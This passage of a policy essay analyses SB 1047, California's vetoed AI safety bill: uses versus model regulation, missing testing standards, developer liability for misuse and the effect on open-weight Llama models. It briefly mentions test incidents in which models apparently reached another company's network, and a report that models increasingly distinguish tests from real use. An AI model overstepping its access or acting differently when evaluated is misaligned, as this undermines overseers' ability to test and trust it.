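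Someone who prefers to regulate uses could reasonably reply that the developer is the user during a test. The developer chooses to run the model, gives it tools and decides whether it can reach the internet, so a law on uses could treat testing as a use. But such a law would impose duties on developers before release, which is much of what the bill's opponents were trying to avoid.

It is also unclear how much SB 1047 would have helped. If these were covered models, then before training them their developers would have needed a protocol, security measures and the ability to shut the models down. But none of those duties specifically required isolating a model from the internet during tests. The bill's pre-release duties would probably not have applied yet, because the final text exempted use exclusively for "training or reasonable evaluation". Lawyers could have disputed whether a test that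 reached another company's network was reasonable.

Neither incident appears to have come near a critical harm. One item on the bill's list covered conduct with limited human oversight that would be a crime if a human did it with the necessary intent or recklessness, and entering a company's systems without permission resembles that. However, the item also required mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the disclosures concerned access to systems, not losses on that scale.

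The bill's 72-hour reporting rule had a lower threshold because it applied even if no one had been harmed. An unplanned intrusion might have qualified as an incident, depending on what the model did and what its testers had asked for. The incidents are therefore clearer evidence for rules on how developers test and contain their models than for the bill's warnings of catastrophe.

### Whether any draft moved towards uses

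No draft made the change that these opponents wanted, but the bill's language about users did shift. *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes an early version that barred release if there was an unreasonable risk of someone exploiting the model's dangerous abilities to cause a critical harm. Later drafts referred instead to harm that the model itself could cause or enable, and the final text changed "could" to "would". Every version required the developer to consider misuse, but the last one required a closer link between the model and the harm.

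By removing the limited duty exemption, the June amendments moved the bill further from a law on uses.

In August, legislators made larger concessions. They replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care" and, according to Platformer, stopped the Attorney General from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That tied enforcement more closely to actual harm, but the developer would still have been the defendant, and the duties before training remained. The NetChoice coalition acknowledged that supporters had adopted amendments in good faith but said none fixed the basic problem. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave a related reason for rejecting the bill.

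The fine-tuning provisions came closest to shifting responsibility to later users. Brookings notes that under the 16 May draft, a company could keep altering another developer's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. The fine-tuning thresholds in later drafts moved some responsibility to a later party, but only if that party had done substantial development of its own. Under both the June draft and the final text, a person who only used a covered model had no safety duties, whatever they used it for.

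## Whether the required safety standards existed

In his letter for Meta, Rob Sherman claimed that SB 1047 relied on standards that did not exist. His complaint was that researchers had not agreed on tests that could show whether a model was safe enough to release. Opponents often conflated this with a separate complaint that legal phrases such as "reasonable assurance" and "unreasonable risk" might be too vague for a developer to follow. Reporters attributed neither complaint to Google.

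Vague wording and the lack of a way to measure compliance are separate faults in a law. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is vague even though every car has a speedometer. A ban on any model that raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than one in a million would be precise, but nobody could apply it, because no test measures that chance.

### Who complained about what

In the coalition letter SIIA published in May, trade groups called the bill's standards "overbroad, vague, and impractical". Mozilla asked legislators in August to define "reasonable assurance" more fully, after consulting open-source developers, academics and businesses. In a July interview, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) asked Wiener what an unreasonable risk is and who decides.

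The June draft's statement that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty answers one popular criticism. In September the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) still accused the bill of demanding "unrealistic guarantees", although by then the standard was reasonable care, which is even further from a guarantee. The June statement doesn't answer Mozilla's criticism, because it doesn't tell developers how far short of certainty they may fall.

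Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, gave the fullest account of the missing tests in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardised evaluations for confirming that a system could cause a critical harm. Twelve days later, in the letter to the Assembly speaker, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo praised the August amendments but repeated the point, and added that specialists disagreed even about the field's scope and definitions. As an example, the House Science Committee Democrats cited a report of "emergent" abilities in language models that, in their view, later statistical work had debunked. That work argued that an ability can seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the test.

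Two trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), made the same complaint about the final bill on 30 August. They wrote that the bill assumed standards existed for measuring misuse and error in the most advanced models, but that none did.

Sherman's phrase "a mandate to meet standards" is slightly misleading, because neither the June draft nor the final text named an external test that a model had to pass. The developer had to choose its own tests, write them into its protocol and justify them. Difficulty would have arisen later if the Attorney General challenged the choice and a court had no accepted test to compare it with.

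### A middling test result

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone make a biological weapon. (The numbers are invented.) It asks two groups of biology graduates to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. One group may search the internet, and the other may also use the model. Experts grade the plans out of 100 and think a plan would need about 80 to work in a laboratory. The internet group averages 30 and the model group 40.

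The comparison with the internet matters legally because the bill has an exclusion for information available elsewhere. The developer can therefore concentrate on the extra ten points when it assesses, as it has to, whether the model is "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling" a critical harm. Ten extra points might not be material if the plan still fails. But the scores are averages, and a few graduates with the model may have written plans that came close to 80.

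Next the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse these requests, and repeats the test. The bill's final text allowed the testing procedure to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". If the model group now averages 32, the developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, because releasing the model would be illegal if it were.

Even if scientists could measure a model's risk perfectly, lawyers might still not have been able to tell from SB 1047 whether that risk was unreasonable. For example, releasing a model might add a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is an average of 0.1 deaths a year. A popular car is involved in far more deaths than that, yet a legislator might sensibly treat one catastrophe as worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents.

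The scientist would be stuck earlier, and a clearer definition of unreasonable risk would not help, because a score of 40 does not convert into a probability. Writing a plan is different from growing a virus, and the graduates may be more or less skilled than real attackers. The testers may have missed the most effective way to prompt the model. Someone may later fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools, which the protocol also had to address.

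The developer could still, for example, release the model only to vetted customers, run a laboratory study or strengthen the safeguards. The California Chamber of Commerce asked in its *Floor Alert* whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead if a developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility of a critical harm". Under the final text it could, because the ban on release covered only unreasonable risks. Every compliance statement also had to estimate the risk that the protocol would fail, which would make little sense if the permitted risk were zero.

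One feature of the final text favours the critics. The duties to write a protocol and add safeguards called for reasonable care, but the ban on release applied whenever there "is an unreasonable risk", with no mention of care. On a literal reading, a developer that tested carefully but misjudged the risk could have met its duty of care and still broken the ban. A court might have read the duties and the ban together to avoid that result, but a developer couldn't have counted on it.

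### Open standards in law

Vagueness alone is a weak objection, since much of the law depends on words like "reasonable". Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and courts apply it to drivers, surgeons and manufacturers without a list of permitted risks. Open wording also goes out of date more slowly than a list of tests. In his 11 August reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) argued that references to NIST standards and industry best practices would let the bill's framework develop with the field. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they insisted on waiting for completely clear standards.

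The comparison with surgeons and car makers defends the bill's wording better than its timing, because AI developers in 2024 lacked the experience that those older professions have. A court judging a surgeon can hear from others who have performed the same operation many times, and can find out what happened to their patients. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the models covered by SB 1047 as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist", so nobody had a record of how careful developers handled them.

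The final text gave courts four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether it was worse than, similar to or better than the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

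A court could judge much of this without an agreed test for biological risk. The bill also required developers to publish their protocols, which would have helped with the comparison with other developers. Over several years, the published protocols might have produced the common practice that Sherman complained was missing. The developer in the example would benefit from knowing that two rivals had released models with similar scores behind similar safeguards, but the first developer to face the question would not have that help. And if all the leading companies tested badly, the comparison would make inadequate testing look normal.

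### What the companies had already promised

Google and Meta had already promised to do much of this testing. In July 2023, they and five other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test models before release, internally and with outside experts, for dangers such as biological and cyber risks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, both joined a larger group of companies that promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would test whether its models reached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

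This closely resembles SB 1047, which asked developers to write their own protocol, choose their own tests, and not release a model if the risk was too high. Wiener cited the Seoul commitments and a July 2024 NIST draft to dispute Lofgren's claim that the standards did not yet exist. Writing for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, Sunny Gandhi made the same argument in *Setting the Record Straight*, citing the White House commitments. In June the privacy committee's staff had written, with some scepticism, that the bill's risk assessments matched procedures that "these developers already claim to implement".

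Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the month before Alice Friend's letter. The framework defines "critical capability levels" as abilities with which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds protections, and the laboratory commits to testing regularly for signs that a model is approaching one. One level covers a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Applying the word "significantly" requires as much judgement as applying "materially" in SB 1047, so Google would have seemed inconsistent if it had used the letter to criticize the bill's wording as vague.

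Meta had no published framework of this kind when Sherman wrote. Its Frontier AI Framework appeared in February 2025, shortly before the French summit, and classifies models by how much they would help someone carry out a specified catastrophe. If a model gives significant help but not enough to complete the attack, Meta treats it as high risk and withholds it until safeguards have reduced the risk. The framework therefore covers something like the middling result above. But Meta also wrote that evaluation science was not yet robust enough to provide definitive numerical measures, and it left the classification to senior staff advised by experts. This is consistent with what Sherman told legislators in June 2024.

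Companies can voluntarily promise to test their models even if no testable legal standard exists. A company that makes such a promise picks the test and the pass mark, can revise both, and mainly faces public criticism if it falls short. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have disputed the same choices in court. Part of the Seoul promise was to work out thresholds that the companies did not yet have, which fits Sherman's remark that industry and governments were still deciding how to test models.

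The promises do undercut the broader claim that testing was too immature to guide any release decision, because Google and Meta had told governments they would use such tests to make those decisions. If a test is good enough for a company to rely on when releasing a model, its results are also some evidence of whether the company took care.

CalChamber's coalition was in a harder position than Meta. Its *Floor Alert* gave its members' White House commitments, and the same NIST draft that Wiener cited, as reasons California did not need a law. Those commitments could protect the public only if the promised testing worked to some degree. The coalition could fairly have argued that testing should stay voluntary while the methods improved, but that is a much weaker claim than saying developers could not do what the bill required.

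Wiener argued that the promises should become law because companies change. "We don’t know who will run these companies in a year or five years", he said in a hearing, according to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told CalMatters that he had witnessed a breach of safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. His allegation does not involve Google or Meta. If it is accurate, better tests would not have prevented the breach, because people bypassed the procedure.

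### Which complaint each amendment answered

By May, legislators had renamed the "positive safety determination" the limited duty exemption and changed its test to "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked dangerous abilities. In the SIIA letter, the coalition objected that only the terminology had changed.

One route to the exemption in the 5 June draft depended on benchmarks. A model could qualify if it was no more capable overall than a model that clearly lacked dangerous abilities, and would score lower than that model on every relevant benchmark. The Frontier Model Division had until July 2026 to issue guidance on which benchmarks counted. Sherman's complaint about missing benchmarks closely fits this provision, but the amendments of 20 June had removed it five days before his letter. He may have been working partly from the older draft, or using "benchmarks" loosely to mean any accepted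 test.

Removing the exemption ended the catch-22 CalChamber had objected to over certifying a model before training it. The same amendments deleted a ban on starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of misuse remained, which had required similar foresight. Developers still had to describe their tests before training, but planning a test is easier than predicting its result. They also lost a protection for good-faith errors. Under the exemption, a developer that made such an error counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties. The changes addressed the complaint about timing but did little about vague wording or missing tests.

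The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," which partly answered the complaint about wording because courts know that standard well. The June draft had instructed the Frontier Model Division to propose model jury instructions based on a similar list of considerations to the one that accompanied the new standard. The final bill included a shorter version of that list in its own text.

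The 5 June draft already required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included NIST's, but the 20 June amendments required them only to consider it. Lofgren's August letter said that firms had to adhere to guidance that did not yet exist, which described the earlier draft better than the later one. Gandhi corrected her on this point and added that NIST had released guidance in July, though Wiener acknowledged that the document was only a draft. The final text added industry best practices and guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body within NIST, to what developers had to consider. Of all the amendments, this came closest to answering Meta because it gave developers somewhere to look for tests, though it could not supply tests that nobody had yet developed.

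Removing the Frontier Model Division from the bill addressed neither complaint. Anthropic had asked legislators to remove it, and Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator that he was open to the idea. But developers that wanted an official to explain which tests were good enough had the most to gain from the division, because its tasks included issuing guidance and standards. Under the final text, the Government Operations Agency would have taken over this work, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and would have had to keep its guidance consistent with that of NIST and the AI Safety Institute.

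The agency had the same deadline for its binding rules on audits. But developers had to start hiring auditors on 1 January 2026, so auditors could have worked for a year without those rules. During that year, Meta's complaint about missing standards would have been true of the audits.

### Testing standards in 2025 and 2026

NIST issued a second draft of its misuse guidance in January 2025, so the document that Wiener had cited was still unfinished after the veto. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities. If SB 1047 had become law, developers would have had to consider guidance from a body whose name and priorities had changed since the Legislature passed the bill.

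The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Yoshua Bengio led for a group of governments, said in January 2025 that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this passage that year in its analysis of SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to put the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google and others into law. That approach does not require an official safety threshold, and the European Union's code of practice similarly leaves developers to define their own levels of risk.

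Bengio and his colleagues were no more optimistic about testing in the second edition of their report, published in February 2026. They wrote that pre-release test results did not reliably predict how models behaved in use, and that models more commonly distinguished tests from real use than before. In the example above, a model that could tell the difference might have helped the graduates less than it would help an attacker. Its score of 40 would then understate the danger, and the developer would have no agreed way to correct the score.

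## Liability for misuse by other people

Many opponents of SB 1047 wrote as if a developer would have to pay for the damage whenever someone else used its model in an attack, whatever it had done to prevent this. Lawyers call that strict liability, and it applies to only a few activities, such as blasting with explosives. In most other cases, the injured party has to show that the firm did something wrong.

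SB 1047 mainly followed the ordinary rule on liability for misuse by other people. The version the California Legislature passed let the Attorney General sue for "a violation of this chapter", and a critical harm was not in itself a violation.

### From an attack to a court order

Suppose a criminal gang subscribes to a company's covered model and uses it to plan a cyberattack on a regional power grid. The outage causes $700 million of damage, and the company knew nothing of the plan. (The case is invented.)

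The damage is above the $500 million threshold for a critical harm, but the Attorney General could have sought a penalty for much less. From 1 January 2026, the final text would have allowed one for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, so one ruined transformer might have been enough. The $500 million threshold still mattered because the developer's safety duties were to prevent critical harms.

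The Attorney General would also have had to show that the company breached one of those duties. If the company had tested the model for help with such attacks, trained it to refuse them and followed its own protocol, the gang's success would not have proved a breach, because the duty was to take reasonable care. A breach would have been easy to show if the company had skipped the tests to meet a launch date.

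The bill came closest to strict liability in its ban on release, which even a careful developer might have broken by misjudging the risk. But a court would still have had to decide how large the risk was at the time of release, and one successful attack would not be enough to determine that.

For a penalty based on actual harm, the violation itself also had to cause the harm. It was not enough that the model had played some part. If the gang would have got around any reasonable safeguard, the company could argue that the missing tests made no difference. It could also dispute what the model contributed, since a model that only translated messages between gang members, for example, would have fallen outside the bill's item on cyberattacks.

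The company probably could not have avoided liability by arguing that the gang committed the crime. Defendants in negligence cases often argue that someone else's crime was the real cause of an injury. But SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers largely to guard against such crimes, so a court would have had little reason to accept that argument.

Only the Attorney General could have brought this case. GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report, notes that the bill gave private citizens no right to sue AI companies. Whistleblowers could have asked a court for protection against retaliation, but the grid's owner and customers would have had to rely on existing law.

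If the Attorney General won, the court could have imposed a civil penalty, issued an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it), and awarded damages and legal fees. The court could also have awarded punitive damages, which California reserves for malice, oppression or fraud. The final text also allowed any other relief the court considered appropriate.

### What a violation could cost

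The March and June drafts both set the penalty at up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. These figures come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the March draft and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the June draft.

By 2 August the base had narrowed to the cost of computing power, according to a letter to Wiener from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024). The change probably came in the amended text of 3 July listed in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), and it remained in the final text.

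All of these drafts set the cap at 10% of a model's qualifying costs for a first violation and 30% for a later one, but they differ on which costs qualify. If a company spent $100 million on computing and $40 million on data and other non-labour items, the June formula would give caps of $14 million and $42 million, while the final formula would give $10 million and $30 million.

The bill covered a newly trained model only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million, so its cap for a first violation would have been above $10 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, the cap would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The final text valued computing at average market prices for cloud services, so a company that trains on its own chips, as Google does, could have faced a cap based on more than it had spent.

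The final text does not specify whether two breaches found in the same investigation would count as a first and a later violation. If they did, the owner of a $100 million model could owe at most $40 million in penalties for the two.

Even that amount is small compared with a $700 million outage. Damages could have been much larger, because the final text set no limit on them. It also did not specify whose losses they would cover, whereas the committees mentioned damages to "persons aggrieved" in their summaries of the earlier drafts.

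Google also sells cloud computing, so it might have had duties as the operator of a computing cluster. The penalties for breaching those duties were lower: up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million in total for related violations.

### Who claimed that liability was automatic

Trade associations made the claim most plainly. In an August letter to Assembly members, published by CCIA (2024), a coalition wrote that SB 1047 held developers liable for "any potential harm" from models built on theirs, regardless of what third parties had done. It compared this to making the designer of a powerful engine guarantee that nobody could build a dangerous car with it, and holding the designer "automatically liable" if someone did. The September veto request published by CCIA repeated the comparison and objected to requiring developers to guarantee what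 others might do years or decades later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted CalChamber's June objection to liability "automatically defaulting to the developer".

The engine comparison is wrong about the bill because SB 1047 did not require a guarantee, and the Attorney General could not win without showing a breach. The coalition's other example, of someone fine-tuning a model on weapons data that its developer had deliberately left out, is better because the developer's duties did extend to some altered copies. This is a particular problem for models that anyone can download.

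Carlos Gaitan, whose San Diego company forecasts the weather with AI, gave the Chronicle a simpler example. If an arsonist used one of his forecasts to start a fire, he said, "I would be liable for that." He accepted that his company was not yet covered but worried that it would be as its models grew. Even if his model had been covered, he could have argued that he had breached no duty, that the fire was not a critical harm, or that the arsonist could have looked up the wind on any weather website.

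Meta's position is harder to classify. As Korte and Gardiner paraphrase it, Sherman's complaint about scenarios that developers could not prevent is closer to an objection to automatic liability than to liability for breaching a duty. But the phrase GovTech quotes from the letter, "disproportionate obligations on model developers", is about duties.

Meta's objection did not depend on liability being automatic. If a law requires something a developer cannot do, the developer breaks the law as soon as it releases the model, and any serious misuse could then lead to a judgment against the developer. In practice, this would be almost as bad as strict liability. But the argument requires the duties to be impossible to meet, which became much less plausible once the standard was reasonable care.

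Reporters attributed neither claim to Google.

Supporters tied liability to fault. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's political action fund, said a company that chose to impose a severe risk "without good justification" should take responsibility for the consequences.

Both sides compared models to cars. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told the Chronicle that a carmaker is liable if its seat belts fail. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill was more like blaming carmakers for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. Under the final text, a developer was more like a carmaker legally required to crash-test its cars. Such a carmaker would be liable for skipping the tests or selling an unreasonably dangerous car, but not for every crash.

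### Suits under existing negligence law

Wiener told the Chronicle that developers would probably face legal liability for these catastrophes anyway. He meant under ordinary tort law, which lets people sue for injuries wrongfully caused by others. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, as the Senate Judiciary Committee restates it, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The section also applies to companies. A victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury.

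A defendant can be liable even when someone else's bad behaviour contributed to the harm. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had sent listeners racing around Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. Two teenage listeners forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station was liable because it could have foreseen that listeners would drive recklessly.

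A deliberate attack on a power grid is a harder case. Courts are usually less willing to hold one party liable for another's intentional crime, and people generally have no duty to control strangers. The victims would argue that the company supplied the gang with a tool it could have made safer, and the company would reply that it could not have foreseen this one use among millions. As of 2024, courts had hardly considered these arguments in cases against AI developers, so Wiener was right to say "probably".

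Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was limited. Contracts govern most software and often bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. That helps a developer against claims from its own customers, but a resident injured in a blackout has no contract with the developer, and a physical injury is not an economic loss.

The firm's point is stronger for businesses that lose only income. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak could not recover lost income through negligence claims if they had suffered no injury or property damage. Much of the $700 million in the hypothetical case might be lost income of this kind, and it is unclear whether the damages available under SB 1047 would have covered it.

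| | Existing negligence law | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | People and businesses harmed | The Attorney General |
| Which models | Any | Covered models and their derivatives |
| Main thing to prove | Lack of ordinary care that caused an injury | Breach of a duty in the bill |
| Whether harm had to come first | Yes, for compensation | No, for an injunction |
| Money at stake | Compensation, and sometimes punitive damages | The same kinds of damages, plus a civil penalty |

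Existing law was broader than SB 1047 in some ways. A fraud victim who lost $20,000 could at least try to sue the developer of a small model under existing law, but the bill would not have helped that person. The bill would mainly have added specific duties to test and document, and allowed a public official to enforce them before anyone was harmed.

Victims might also have been able to use the bill indirectly, in their own negligence suits. California courts presume a lack of care when a defendant has broken a law meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. If the Attorney General had shown that a company skipped a required test, injured residents could have relied on the same breach. Wiener's March draft would have required the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions for private suits by individuals injured by a model's hazardous capability.

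That weakens Wiener's claim, also reported by the Chronicle, that the bill's liability was extremely narrow. The Attorney General's powers were narrow in that they concerned safety duties for a few very expensive models, but those duties could also have made private negligence suits easier to win. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the bill, suggests in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the bill might instead help companies avoid lawsuits by making their systems safer.

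### Whether the state could act before any harm

Press summaries differ on how the August amendments limited the Attorney General's power to sue before harm occurred. Platformer reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Consumer Watchdog wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only for an injunction, and only after an event.

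Neither description matches the final text, which requires harm or an imminent threat for the civil penalty but lists injunctions separately, without that condition. Platformer's article also says the Attorney General could seek an injunction against a company that released a model he considered unsafe, which is closer to the wording. Consumer Watchdog was writing on 16 August, the day after the committee vote and three days before the amended draft appeared.

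In the committees' summaries of the March and June drafts, the condition applies instead to injunctions, damages and shutdown orders. The summaries mention no such condition for the penalty, so a developer might have been fined for a breach that had endangered nobody.

The amendments restricted fines before any harm occurred, but still let the Attorney General go to court. Suppose an employee told the Attorney General that the company had skipped its tests for cyberattacks and would release the model the next week. Under the final text, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release, but could have obtained a penalty only by showing that the violation was an imminent threat to public safety.

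The March and June summaries mention orders to shut a model down completely or to delete it and its weights. The list of remedies in the final text includes neither, although a court might still have ordered them under its general power to grant injunctions and other relief.

### Harms that did not count

Legislators also changed which harms a developer could be blamed for in the amendments of 20 June. Before then, a harm counted only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this excluded too many harms. They wrote that the bill might not apply if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife.

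The amendments replaced this comparison with an exclusion for harm from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". Staff called the new version imperfect too. It gave AI some of the protection that Section 230 gives the internet, and it did not account for information online that might have come from another advanced model.

The final text fixed the second problem by requiring that an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from a source other than a covered model or derivative. That made the exclusion less generous to developers, because a method published only in a few specialist journals is public, but an ordinary person might not reasonably be able to find it. The exclusion also applied only to information, so it would not cover a model that broke into the grid by itself, even if the techniques it used were widely published.

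The final text contains two further exclusions that are not in the June draft the committee printed. One covered a model that contributed nothing material to the harmful software it was combined with. If a gang had written its own attack program and used the model only to format the program's reports, the model's developer could have relied on this exclusion.

The final text of SB 1047 excluded from its definition of critical harm any harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled. The word "storage" limited this protection, because a developer that guarded its weights badly could still have been responsible for what a thief did with them. The final text also changed "enabled" to "materially enabled" in the main definition, so a trivial contribution to a harm would not have counted.

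### Perjury and the claim about prison

Y Combinator exaggerated a real provision when it claimed that developers could go to prison for someone else's misuse. Reporters did not attribute this claim to Google or Meta. The limited duty exemption was removed in June, but under the 20 June draft developers still certified their compliance under penalty of perjury.

Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement. Suppose an officer certified that the company's tests had found no serious help from its model with attacks on power grids. If the gang then used the model in such an attack, the tests would prove inadequate, but the officer would not have lied. Hiding a test that had found such help could be perjury. Wiener told the Chronicle that a company could face criminal liability only if it lied about safety testing.

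Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful argument than Y Combinator did. Officers would have had to swear to the size of possible catastrophes and the chance that their safeguards would fail. Those are matters of judgement, and the firm feared that an officer who left out an unlikely catastrophe could be prosecuted. It also predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. That prediction is more convincing than the fear of prosecution, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an officer had knowingly lied about an uncertain estimate.

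The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, as the press reported. The bill still required a senior officer to sign the yearly statement but no longer attached a criminal penalty to it. The Attorney General could still have brought a civil case over false or materially misleading statements about a protocol if those statements also violated other state law.

### The exposure that remained

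After these changes, a customer's crime could still have cost a developer a great deal of money if it had breached its duties. The bill limited the penalty but not the damages, and an injunction could have kept a model off the market. Even a developer that had tested carefully faced some risk from the ban on release.

The developer could not have shifted this liability to its customers. Software companies often use their terms of service to make customers responsible for misuse, but the bill's final text voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation onto someone in exchange for access to the developer's products. Nor could Meta have avoided liability by putting its models in a subsidiary with no money, because the bill required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate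 a judgment.

Full compliance also would not have protected Google or Meta from victims' negligence suits. The bill's duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a company could satisfy the Attorney General and still lose a suit brought by an injured resident. However, the company's protocol and test records would have been useful evidence that it had taken care.

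## The effect on open-weight models

A company that sells access to a model can see what its customers ask for, close the account of anyone who misuses it, and quickly change the model for everyone. Meta gave up this control when it put Llama's weights online, because anyone could then run and retrain the model without Meta knowing. The Los Angeles Times reported that by mid-August 2024, Meta was claiming 20 million downloads of Llama 3, which it had released in April.

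SB 1047 would have given developers of covered models duties concerning derivatives of those models, which included all downloaded copies, even unaltered ones. This is the most likely reason open source was Meta's central concern. GovTech's *California Law Would Safeguard Public Against AI Risks* quotes Rob Sherman's letter most fully on this point. He distinguished the model's developer from the businesses that build it into services and from the people who use those services. He wrote that the bill's "fundamental flaw" was to burden developers "for parts of the ecosystem over which they have no control".

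Meta predicted that the legal risk would lead to fewer open releases, which would hurt startups and make AI less safe. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched, made much the same argument in May. Unlike the reported parts of Meta's letter, the group's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* also proposed changes. It asked legislators to make the limited duty exemption workable for responsible open-source developers, and otherwise to limit developers' duties to situations they control.

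### Duties concerning copies on other people's computers

The bill's final text limited some duties to derivatives that the developer controlled. These were the duties to protect derivatives from tampering, to be able to shut them down, and to report safety incidents affecting them. Meta would not have had to protect or shut down a copy of Llama on someone else's computer.

Other duties in the bill had no such limit. Developers had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, take reasonable care to add safeguards against that harm, and make derivatives' actions traceable as far as reasonably possible. The ban on release also applied if a derivative posed that risk.

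These duties mostly required Meta to assess a model before release, so it would not have had to track every copy afterwards. Its engineers could have fine-tuned a new model to remove its refusals, as an attacker would, and then tested what it could do. If the altered model gave no serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack, Meta could have published the weights.

If testing had found a dangerous ability in a model, Meta would have had a much harder time dealing with it than a company with a closed model. The closed company can still rely on its control over access. An open developer has to remove the ability from the model, perhaps by leaving certain data out of training, or keep the weights private. SB 1047 applied the same safety duties to open and closed models, but they were harder to meet for a developer that planned to give its weights away.

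The June draft left the original developer responsible for a model even after someone else had fine-tuned it with almost a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strongly favoured the bill but had doubts about this provision. In a rough comparison, they noted that OpenAI's models reportedly began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety over such a wide range of fine-tuning. Their solution was to let a state body revise the computing thresholds from 2027.

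### Whether Llama would have been covered

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then the most powerful open-weight model, on 23 July 2024. A standard rule of thumb gives the computing needed to train such a model: multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six, because each parameter takes part in about six operations for each token. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

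6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This matches Meta's own figure, reported in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, and is 38 percent of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the article, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024, so training Llama would have cost about $38 million at that rate. The model was therefore well below both thresholds, and the $100 million condition would still have excluded it even if state regulators had later lowered the computing threshold.

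A successor with about 1.6 times as many parameters, trained on 1.6 times as much text, would have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. Many people expected models to reach it soon. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) predicted in July that models would pass it within a year, and Understanding AI wrote that Meta's next generation could easily pass it.

Llama 4 probably did not exceed SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Its largest version, Behemoth, which Meta previewed in April 2025, had nearly two trillion parameters but used only 288 billion of them for any one token. Meta said it used more than 30 trillion tokens of training data. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, or half the threshold. This estimate leaves out any later training, but Behemoth would have needed about 58 trillion tokens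 to exceed the threshold.

SB 1047 would probably have imposed no duties on Meta for any Llama model it had announced by then. Sherman could not have known that in June 2024. A company planning a larger model would also have had to consider the bill early, because it imposed duties before training began.

### Full shutdown

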